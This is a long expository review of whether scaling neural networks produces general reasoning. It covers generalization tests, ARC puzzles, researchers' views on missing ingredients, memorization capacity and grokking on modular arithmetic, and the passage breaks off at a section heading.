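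The networks did learn to combine "jump" with other words after more examples. With eight such combinations in the training data, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Lake and Baroni conclude that the networks generalize powerfully but gradually, not all at once as they would if they had learned a rule. The networks also made strange errors in the "turn left" test. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

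*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputes what these results prove, arguing that the test does not necessarily measure strong generalization. One reasonable objection is that a network trained on nothing else has little basis for treating "jump" like "walk". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a later version of the test addressed some of the criticism by rearranging only words that the networks had already seen in combination, and it led to the same conclusion as the original. Convolutional networks did better but still made unsystematic errors.

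Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs with between 25 and 400 hidden units per layer, and the best one on long commands had only 50. That suggests that capacity did not limit these networks, but it is weak evidence about a model with hundreds of billions of parameters trained on most of the web.

### The argument applied to language models

Emily Bender and colleagues gave the distribution view its best-known phrase in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model strings together pieces of language according to how often those pieces occur together, without reference to what they mean. Their claim is more about meaning than novelty. A model that works this way might still solve new problems, which would leave open whether the term still applied.

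*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) takes a more measurable approach, setting out how training on next-word prediction should affect a language model. A model might do worse, for example, when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. One of the tasks is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can apply it equally well to sense and nonsense, so a difference in a model's accuracy between the two would be an effect of its training. The paper does not treat such effects as proof that a model cannot do the task, and calls it remarkable that a next-word predictor can do rot-13 at all.

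This claim is more modest than the distribution view. Traces of the training data can shrink as models improve without disappearing entirely, whereas a limit set by the training data should stay fixed. Tests on altered versions of familiar problems can show whether these traces shrink as models get larger.

### What the theorems establish

Supporters of the distribution view often cite two mathematical results. The first, the no-free-lunch theorem, states that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. In the copying task with five-digit binary numbers, for example, the training data fix the correct output for the 16 even numbers, but each of the 16 odd numbers could still have any of 32 outputs. That leaves 32^16, or about 10^24, functions that fit the training data. Averaged over all of them, any guess about an odd number is right one time in 32. For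 the last digit, copying the input does no better than writing 0 or choosing at random.

But the theorem applies to people as much as to networks, and people still generalize. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about are a very unusual sample of all possible problems. They share much of their structure, and neural networks tend toward the kind of solution that suits them. Nearly all of those 10^24 functions have no description much shorter than a list of their outputs, so a learner that prefers short descriptions can rule out almost all of them at once.

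That answers the theorem, but it doesn't fully solve the problem with Marcus's network. "Copy every digit" is a short rule, and so is "copy every digit but the last, and write 0 there". A general preference for simplicity doesn't rule out either, so something more specific has to favor the human answer.

The other result concerns a change in the source of the data. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that, for yes-or-no predictions,

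error on new data ≤ error on the training distribution + d/2 + λ

Here d is the distance between the two distributions. Any two networks of the given design disagree on some fraction of the old data and some fraction of the new data. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of networks, so it lies between 0 and 2. λ is the lowest combined error any single network of that design could have on both distributions.

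For the last digit in the copying task, one possible network copies the digit and another always writes 0. Their outputs match on every even number and differ on every odd one, so d is 2. The copying network makes no errors on even or odd numbers, so λ is 0. For a network with no training errors, the bound on its error on odd numbers is therefore 0 + 2/2 + 0 = 1, or 100%, which every network meets.

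If a larger network can do everything a smaller one can, every pair of networks that told the two distributions apart is still available, so d in this bound cannot fall and may rise, and only λ can improve. Extra parameters alone therefore cannot make the bound a useful guarantee when the data change too much. But the error can still be low, because the bound is only an upper limit. The network with shared weights, for example, got every odd number right.

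Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives conditions under which a learner can stably extrapolate a function with a very large number of inputs. Under these conditions, the error outside the sampled region still falls at a predictable rate, though perhaps more slowly than inside it. The result depends on knowing in advance how much the inputs differ in importance, which nobody knows for human language.

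### Is every new input already extrapolation?

A popular version of the distribution view is that networks can interpolate between their training examples but cannot extrapolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, dispute this with a geometric argument. By their definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies within the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the examples. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They argue that when the data have more than 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies within the hull.

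A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a training set has 100 examples, each with 100 independent measurements. On any one measurement, a new example has a 99/101, or about 98%, chance of falling between the smallest and largest training values. The chance that it does so on all 100 is only 14%. The chance that it falls inside the hull is lower still, because the hull is much smaller than the box formed by those ranges. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also argues that generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation, even when the new data come from the same source as the old. Real data have fewer independent dimensions than they have raw measurements, but *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classifiers still need significant, though limited, extrapolation in a space of 64 dimensions.

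Networks therefore do not succeed only by interpolating in this sense. The distribution view still mostly holds, however, because its more careful defenders use a different definition. A new photograph of a cat may lie outside the hull and still be an ordinary photograph of a cat. Marcus defines the training space by features, so an input is outside it if it has a feature value that never occurred in training, such as a 1 in the last place. If a network has seen 101 and 011, then 111 lies outside their hull but inside Marcus's training space, because each of its digits has occurred in its place before. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the geometric definition is a poor guide to how well a network will generalize.

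### Can the claim fail?

The main weakness of the distribution view is its claim that training data always limit a network. When Marcus argued that deep learning could only interpolate, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich answered that no method extrapolates. According to Mitchell and colleagues, he said that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. They offer Edmond Halley as a counterexample. In 1705 Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict that a comet would return around 1758, though its orbit of about 75 years was more than twice as long as that of any planet then known. But Dietterich's description fits Halley's prediction too, because comets and planets are the same kind of thing under the law of gravity.

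Lake and Baroni similarly write that the training and test commands in their experiment would look quite alike to a learner that had extracted the rules. If so, any network's success on the test shows that the test was in-distribution after all. A proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training text, but its individual steps probably resemble steps that were. Someone who counts every problem as in-distribution once it is solved makes a claim that no experiment could refute and that applies equally to human mathematicians. The compression view has the same weakness when its defenders attribute every advance to abilities the network already had.

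The claim becomes testable when its defenders specify the training data, and how the new inputs differ from them, before the test. Marcus did this in 1998, predicting that a network that learns each weight independently would fail on feature values it had never seen, however many hidden units it had. The prediction held for those networks, and later experiments with shared weights showed its limits. Such predictions are harder to make about commercial language models, partly because their developers rarely disclose the training data.

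### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or enough data. His example is a lookup table that answers each new situation with the stored response to the most similar old one. Given unlimited recorded play, such a table could master any video game. More data would make it more skilled, but its ability to handle situations unlike its examples would depend entirely on its fixed measure of similarity.

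In 2019 Chollet regarded deep learning as much like a lookup table. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Still, a network differs from a lookup table in an important way, because it learns its own measure of similarity. More data or parameters might therefore change which situations it treats as alike. Chollet allows that methods derived from deep learning might generalize more strongly, but insists that high scores alone could not show it.

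He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. Suppose two networks with similar knowledge and experience must work out what an unfamiliar arithmetical symbol means. If one needs ten examples and the other ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up equally accurate. The tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system, because otherwise the developers may have done the generalizing.

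Because the researcher fixes the task and the number of examples in advance, a success can't be reclassified afterwards, and the result stands even if later models train on that task. The test also replaces "always" with a matter of degree. Larger networks trained on the same data should need about as many examples of a truly unfamiliar task as smaller ones do if the distribution view is right, and far fewer if the compression view is right.

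Chollet created the ARC puzzles to apply the definition. They require only knowledge that he considers innate or nearly innate in people, such as how to count and that objects persist. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) agrees that a developer cannot easily meet such a standard by adding training data, but warns that the standard may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

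With language models, it is also unclear what should count as the learner. In Chollet's formal scheme, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a skill program it produces. This scheme suits a network that plays one game, but a language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. It can look like a quick learner when judged on those examples, even though its pretraining requires vastly more text than a person ever reads.

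## The case that size is one ingredient among several

People who hold the mixed view agree that general reasoning needs something besides size, but they agree on little else. Each names a different missing ingredient, and several have founded companies to supply it, so they have a commercial interest in their claims about the limits of today's models.

### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever, who gave the compression view its mathematical form in 2023 and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling in Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Companies liked scaling because more data and computation reliably gave better models, while research might yield nothing. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything.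 He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalize much worse than people. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and, when told about that, bring back the first. He compares current models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and most people would expect the second student to have the better career.

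Sutskever grants that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, but he considers mathematics and programming too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better way of learning than neural networks do. The argument is suggestive, though mathematics may draw on much older abilities for handling space, quantity and language.

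Sutskever has ideas about this better way of learning but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside SSI can assess them. He does discuss value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach learns nothing until it submits an answer. With a value function, it could learn much earlier that the approach is failing. But Sutskever says a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly, so value functions can't be all he thinks is missing.

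Sutskever also thinks the goal should be a system that keeps learning on the job, as people do, instead of one that knows everything when training ends. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relays unconfirmed claims that SSI's first model changes its parameters while it reads a document, which would fit his argument. SSI has not given up on size. NVIDIA (2026) quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up" when it announced a partnership that will increase SSI's computing power tenfold.

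In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on recurrent networks. Marcus treats this as a concession that scaling has failed. The remark supports a weaker claim, since a better architecture could exist even if scaling the present one would eventually produce general reasoning. Much of the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks also came from making better use of extra parameters and data.

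### Rewards from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, blame next-token prediction itself for weak general reasoning. A network trained on sums can lower its loss by learning their format without learning to add. Most text on the internet records the results of human thinking without the steps, and lines that show the procedure, such as "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12", are scarce. They propose using reinforcement learning from the beginning, instead of after pretraining, to train a network to generate the steps itself.

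To show that current training falls short, researchers asked six models to write simple programs in two deliberately obscure programming languages. The instructions included the full rules and worked examples. The models averaged 12% in one language and 29% in the other, Befunge, although such tasks are easy for them in Python. Size helped a great deal with the easiest task, printing two-letter words. Given one worked example, Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote correct Befunge programs for this task 19% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 92% with 70 billion. Asked for a program that outputs Fibonacci numbers, the smaller version never succeeded and the larger one succeeded 2% of the time.

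OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, did far better than the other five models in the harder language. But even with ten worked examples, it succeeded at printing only 65.5% of the time and at sorting five elements 1% of the time. These results fit the view that size is one ingredient among several, but all six models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

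The case for starting with rewards comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, skipped the imitation and played better than AlphaGo. AlphaZero differed in other ways too, so Han and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 9 × 9 board. Their reward-only program won every game against one that had only imitated top players. They also tested it against a program that learned from rewards after imitation, with a penalty for departing from what it had imitated. The reward-only program won 66% of games when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was stricter. Developers use such penalties with language models to stop them from producing gibberish that scores well. Han and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of program could end up playing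 equally well.

Neural networks can learn Go from rewards alone far more easily than they can learn language, because Go has a small board and a clear winner. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10^46 possible sequences of ten tokens, so an untrained network would almost never write anything worth rewarding. Han and colleagues suggest training first on artificial tasks that use few symbols, then keeping the network's middle layers and adapting the rest to language, though nobody knows whether the skills would transfer.

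One proposal is to store facts in a separate memory, from which a reasoning network reads a little at a time. Its proponents discuss the objection that knowledge and reasoning may be inseparable. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup instead of a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just remembering what people do.

### Predicting the consequences of actions

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as a $1.03 billion bet. LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A robot with a good world model could work out that pushing a cup would knock it off the table, and choose another action. AMI's design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead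 of every pixel, because details such as the exact movement of leaves are unpredictable and unimportant.

LeCun argues that text contains too little of the necessary information. According to *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, an article in the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, he compares a language model with a four-year-old child. The model is trained on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes of text. The child has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes of visual data per second, or roughly 115 terabytes (the article rounds this down to nearly 100).

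However, raw bytes are a poor measure of information. One moment of vision is almost identical to the next, so a recording of a child's visual input would compress far more than text does. Children born blind learn to reason without any visual data. The comparison works better as an argument that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world than as one about reasoning in general.

LeCun's statements in 2026 vary in strength. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end, which is close to the distribution view. In October, he said that these models excel at mathematics and programming, where sequences are predictable, but fall short in the physical world (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). He added that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can. Someone who takes general reasoning to mean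 writing proofs and programs could accept all of this and still hold the compression view.

### Searching for programs

Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wants to combine neural networks with a search over programs. In his account, networks are good at intuition, such as quickly recognizing that one thing resembles another. But a new rule often has to be assembled from exact steps, and a program with one wrong step may be useless. The search tries combinations of steps and checks them against the examples, while the network suggests which ones to try first.

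The network's suggestions matter because the number of possible programs grows quickly with length. With 50 possible steps, there are 50^6, or about 16 billion, six-step programs. If a network could narrow the choice to five plausible steps each time, only 15,625 would remain. But the search would miss the solution if the right step were not among those five. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to build systems of this kind.

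### Small systems that solve puzzles

If revision and search can provide some of the gains that people expect from size, small systems should be able to solve problems that are hard for much larger ones. Three systems have done this on ARC, whose puzzles each show a few pairs of colored grids linked by a hidden rule.

The smallest network is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in 2025. It has two layers and about 7 million parameters; GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. The network updates the notes six times, using the puzzle and the draft, and then updates the draft once. It does this three times in a round and can run 16 rounds, so it applies the same two layers up to 336 times before it gives its final answer. The model solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first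 ARC test and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, had scored about 16% and 1%.

Adding layers made the tiny model worse at solving hard Sudoku puzzles. Trained on about 1,000 puzzles, it solved 87% of the test puzzles with two layers and about 80% with four. The four-layer version overfitted, as Kim and colleagues' networks did when trained on limited text under standard settings.

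NVARC, a system by researchers at Nvidia, won the ARC Prize 2025 competition, scoring about 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its main component is a language model with 4 billion parameters, which the team trained further on a large collection of artificial puzzles. Before answering each test puzzle, the system briefly trains again on rotated and recolored copies of that puzzle's examples. The small model's success still depended partly on size, because much larger language models had helped write the artificial puzzles.

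AlexNot, a system by Case and Danger, doesn't use a neural network. It searches by repeatedly changing candidate programs and keeping the short ones that make few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest which changes to try, a job Chollet would give to a neural network. The search produces a range of possible answers, weighted by how plausible they are.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this score with the top three in the 2025 competition, but those were on hidden puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones. The better evidence is that AlexNot and NVARC together scored 31.53% on the competition's online leaderboard, whose puzzles are hidden. This is higher than NVARC's winning score, but the final round used different puzzles, so the difference doesn't measure exactly what AlexNot added.

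Defenders of size reply that developers built or trained each of these systems for one family of puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model can't read a sentence, and it must train on a new puzzle's examples before attempting that puzzle. AlexNot's developers chose its hand-written concepts because ARC uses them, and by Chollet's own definition of intelligence such built-in knowledge counts against it. But Case and Danger's second version rediscovers equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements, which suggests that the method is more general than either program. They present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not want the field to give up neural networks.

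These three systems show that a solver can find some unfamiliar rules without billions of parameters, so a large model's success on such puzzles is weak evidence that it needed to be large. But the reply seems right about breadth. A general reasoner also has to know what a contract is, how bread rises and what people mean by a hint, and none of the three systems offers a way to learn this without a large network.

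### What extra parameters buy

One version of the mixed view is that more parameters mainly add this kind of knowledge. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. At each of nine amounts of computation, they trained networks of different sizes, ranging overall from 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They checked which size gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to factual questions and to programming tasks, using 19 datasets in all.

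Roberts and colleagues found that factual questions called for larger networks trained on less text than the best balance for overall loss, while code called for smaller networks trained on more text. They suspect that facts are harder to compress. A short rule can replace a list of sums, for example, but not a telephone directory.

The training text could also explain the result, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. When the team increased the share of code, the best network for code became larger. But with equal shares of relevant text, the best network for factual questions still had more parameters than the best one for code. The team had the resources to run this check only at the smallest amount of computation.

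The finding is easy to overstate. At these scales, the same computation improved performance on code more when used to train on more text than when used to train a larger network, but that doesn't mean larger networks fail to improve at code. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, because programmers rely on remembered commands and conventions. And the team measured the probability a network assigned to the reference answer, not whether it could write a working program.

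### The supply of human text

If reasoning benefits more from data than from parameters, a shortage of data is a serious problem for scaling. Sutskever says pretraining will eventually run out of data. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and some repetition in training, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

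A supply of 300 trillion tokens is 15 times the 20 trillion in LeCun's example. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, it would be enough to train a network of 15 trillion parameters. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, going from 20 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.04 with the original constants and 0.02 with the corrected ones. Both amounts of text are far larger than those in the experiments behind the formula, and a small reduction in loss may bring a large gain in ability, as Pachocki argues. Still, by this estimate, most of the reduction in loss that more text can bring has already been achieved.

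Models can write their own training text, which is the usual reply, but this approach has limits. Paraphrasing existing text only stretches the supply, and Qin and colleagues found that its benefits level off. Training on unfiltered model output can do harm. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models is trained only on the previous one's output, rare things disappear first and quality then declines.

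Synthetic data works better when something other than the model checks it. A network could write a million sums, a calculator could discard the wrong ones, and the rest would be new and correct training text. Computers can check proofs and run programs in the same way, so the supply of mathematics and code is much less limited than the supply of human writing. No such checker exists for most of history, law or everyday judgment. Where synthetic data does work, it also gives some support to the view that size is one ingredient among several, because the extra information comes from the checker and from the search for answers that pass, which a larger network alone would not supply.

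## Do extra parameters store examples or learn rules?

One version of the mixed view holds that extra parameters mainly give a network room for facts. If so, a larger network would store more of its training examples without getting better at the rules behind them. This is hard to test on web text because nobody knows which of its sentences a rule could have produced. Researchers therefore train small networks on tasks whose rule they know, hold some cases out of training, and see how well the network handles them as it grows.

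### How much a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much networks can store by training them on random strings. No rule predicts a random string, so a network that can predict one must have memorized it. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. The team trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sets of different sizes, then measured how many bits each trained network saved in encoding its set.

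The networks memorized small sets completely. With larger sets, the amount they memorized rose to a ceiling and stayed there. For a network of 6.86 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Across all the designs, the ceiling averaged 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, and only 3.8 when each took up 32. The team's summary figure is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

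Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) got only 0.785 bits per parameter when they trained small transformers on random labels. A four- to fivefold difference matters much less here than it would for estimating a commercial model's size from its factual knowledge, because most of the gaps between capacity and data in these experiments are far wider.

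### Room for the whole table

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113, or 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes log2 113 = 6.82 bits to store, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network of about 24,000 parameters could hold the table. At Song and Ye's lower figure, it would take about 111,000 parameters.

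In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. Its dimensions imply roughly 227,000 parameters, enough to store the full table nine times over at 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained it on only 30% of the sums, whose answers amount to about 26,000 bits, so it had room to store them all without finding a rule. For thousands of passes through the data it behaved as if it had only a table, but then it began to get the other 70% of the sums right as well.

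### Grokking

Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking, a name that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on equations from tables of various operations. Each number was a separate token with no digits, so the network started with no information that 5 comes after 4 and had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

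In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network was trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Someone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

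The network took longer to learn the rule when it saw less of the table. On one task, when it saw between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median learning time by 40% to 50%. It did not learn some rules in the time allowed. For example, even after memorizing as much as 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it could not fill in the rest.

### What the network learned

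Nanda and colleagues took their trained network apart and found an algorithm based on rotation. For 100 + 50, it works roughly like this:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. At the simplest frequency, 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 50 becomes 50/113. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these with standard identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the sine and cosine of the two angles added together. The total is 150/113 of a turn, the same position on the circle as 37/113.
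3. For every candidate answer, it computes the cosine of the difference between that position and the candidate's own angle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the candidate is 37.

With only this frequency, 38 would be almost as good an answer as 37, because its cosine is 0.998 and 37's is 1. The network instead used five faster frequencies, which go around the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times while the simplest goes around once. If the five cosines are added with equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

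The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A formula built from the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

A network can be learning a rule while its test accuracy stays flat. The rotation algorithm formed gradually, but accuracy on new sums stayed poor because the memorized answers interfered with it. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, removed the memorized answers.

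Researchers can also miss a rule that a network has learned. Earlier analyses of networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime had found a dense mixture of frequencies and no clear procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the network first converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does with logarithms, and that the mixture appeared because the earlier analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition. But networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism.

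The network's method for addition modulo 113 is a real rule, though a narrow one. It covers only 113 symbols, all of which appeared in training, and it would not work for addition modulo 114 without further training. The held-out sums lie inside what Marcus calls the training space, because each number had already appeared in each position. The distribution view can accommodate this result more easily than its critics sometimes suggest.

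### Why a rule can win when a table would fit

According to the compression argument, networks should learn rules because rules are shorter than the lists of examples they replace. But the usual training procedure does not reward shorter descriptions, so a network with spare capacity gains nothing directly from compression. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues offer an explanation for rule learning that does not depend on limited capacity. They describe two competing sets of connections inside the network, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The memorizing set forms faster, but the generalizing set can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, which weight decay favors.

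Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network needs one unit of weight to memorize each sum and 1,000 units to implement the rotation algorithm, however many sums it covers. With 500 training sums, memorizing takes less weight, so weight decay doesn't push the network toward the algorithm. With the 3,800 sums that Nanda and colleagues used, the algorithm takes much less weight, so the network gradually shifts to it. Weight decay penalizes the size of the weights, not their number, so spare parameters don't remove the pressure toward the algorithm.

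Nanda and colleagues found that their network did not grok without some such pressure, which supports this account. But the account must be incomplete, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run and the network still found the rule. Weight decay was the most effective aid they tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others.

The long delay before a network generalizes is not essential either. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Using this finding, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

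Song and Ye studied how the number of parameters affects the delay between memorizing the training examples and learning the rule, using division modulo various primes. Their smallest networks learned neither. Somewhat larger ones learned both together, even when they had ample room to memorize the data. Still larger ones memorized first and generalized later.

They explain this as a race between memorizing the examples and finding the rule. Memorizing takes longer when the data would fill more of the network's capacity. By their fitted formula, it takes about 3,100 passes through the data when they would fill half the capacity, but only 37 when they would fill a tenth. Each doubling of parameters also roughly halved the number of passes needed to find the rule, but it sped up memorizing even more. So a large network that memorizes first may still find the rule sooner than a small one that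 never memorizes.

More data had the opposite effect, making networks less likely to memorize first. Larger primes have larger tables, and Song and Ye's formulas predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of network would consistently memorize first. This boundary was approximate. They found five exceptions between 173 and 191, but none of the sizes they tried consistently memorized first at 193, 197 or 199.

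### Studies that point in opposite directions

Four studies ask more directly whether larger networks are better or worse at learning rules. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report that small networks extrapolate while large ones memorize. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) find that loss on unseen inferences can fall and then rise again as networks grow. The title of Redhardt, Akram and Schug's *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) gives its main result, which concerns new combinations of familiar parts. The fourth, *Why Larger Models Learn More* by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), finds that only larger networks learn rare tasks. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who compared compression with benchmark scores.)

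| Study | Parameters | Task | Training data | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barron and White | 1,460 to 10.6 million | Single-digit sums and differences | 196 expressions, repeated thousands of times | Only the smallest network solves the held-out cases |
| Wang and colleagues | Many sizes, to locate the best one | Missing links in a knowledge graph | The links of one graph, repeated | Loss on new links falls, then rises if training goes on too long |
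| Redhardt and colleagues | Roughly 100,000 to 10 million | New combinations of known modules | Fresh samples from many combinations | Better results on held-out combinations |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 million to 4 billion | Comparison and modular addition, mixed into ordinary text | Up to 210 billion tokens | Rarer tasks become learnable |

### When the large network memorizes

Barron and White trained networks on every sum and difference of two digits except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They then gave each network ten attempts at each of those four problems. The network with 1,460 parameters got all 40 right. Three larger networks, with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters, got none right, although they answered everything else perfectly.

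Barron and White conclude that a small network learns the structure because it lacks the room to memorize. They may be right, but at 3.6 bits per parameter, even the smallest network could hold more than 5,000 bits. The 196 training answers take at most about 830 bits, since each is one of 19 numbers. The smallest network's real capacity was probably lower than this estimate, because a network of almost the same design learned only 8% of a list of 50 capital cities, while all the larger ones learned the whole list.

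Given numbers up to 19, the small network got none of the new sums and about 5% of the new differences right. Barron and White call this narrow extrapolation, not evidence of a general procedure. The whole comparison is based on only four questions about one pair of digits.

Barron and White trained their largest network for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would grok, and it did not. But their settings made grokking unlikely, because weight decay did little to erode memorized answers. At each step, weight decay shrinks a parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, that fraction was 0.001 × 1, enough to shrink an unused parameter more than 20,000-fold over 10,000 steps. In Barron and White's long run, it was at most 0.000001 × 0.1, which shrinks an unused parameter by at most about 14% over 1.5 million steps.

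This does not explain why the two middle-sized networks failed, because they still failed in a control experiment with much stronger weight decay. Varma and colleagues' account suggests they may have failed because a table of only 196 examples takes less weight than a rule.

Wang and colleagues tested whether networks could deduce new facts from those they were trained on. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. They trained networks on such links, using random numbers in place of names so that the wording gave no clues. They then asked the networks to complete links they had never seen but could deduce, choosing from ten possible endings. The networks had to answer without writing out any steps.

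As the networks grew, training loss kept falling, but loss on the new links fell and then rose. Wang and colleagues explain that this rise appears only after prolonged training, when the larger networks overfit. If training stops at the best moment, a larger network can match the smaller one, so the study is mostly about the smallest network that is good enough rather than a case against large ones.

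The size of the smallest sufficient network depends on the graph. Wang and colleagues measured a graph's complexity by the information in a random walk through it, and found that the network needs about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. That is hundreds of times lower than the capacity for random strings. They suggest that this is partly because reasoning over facts is much harder than storing them, but note that the two figures measure different things, so the ratio between them should not be taken as how many times more parameters reasoning needs.

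The amount of training data matters as well as its complexity. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained networks to answer questions that require two, three or four reasoning steps at once. The networks learned to do this, but the amount of data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of layers they needed grew only linearly. Teaching the steps in a suitable order reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

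### When the large network generalizes

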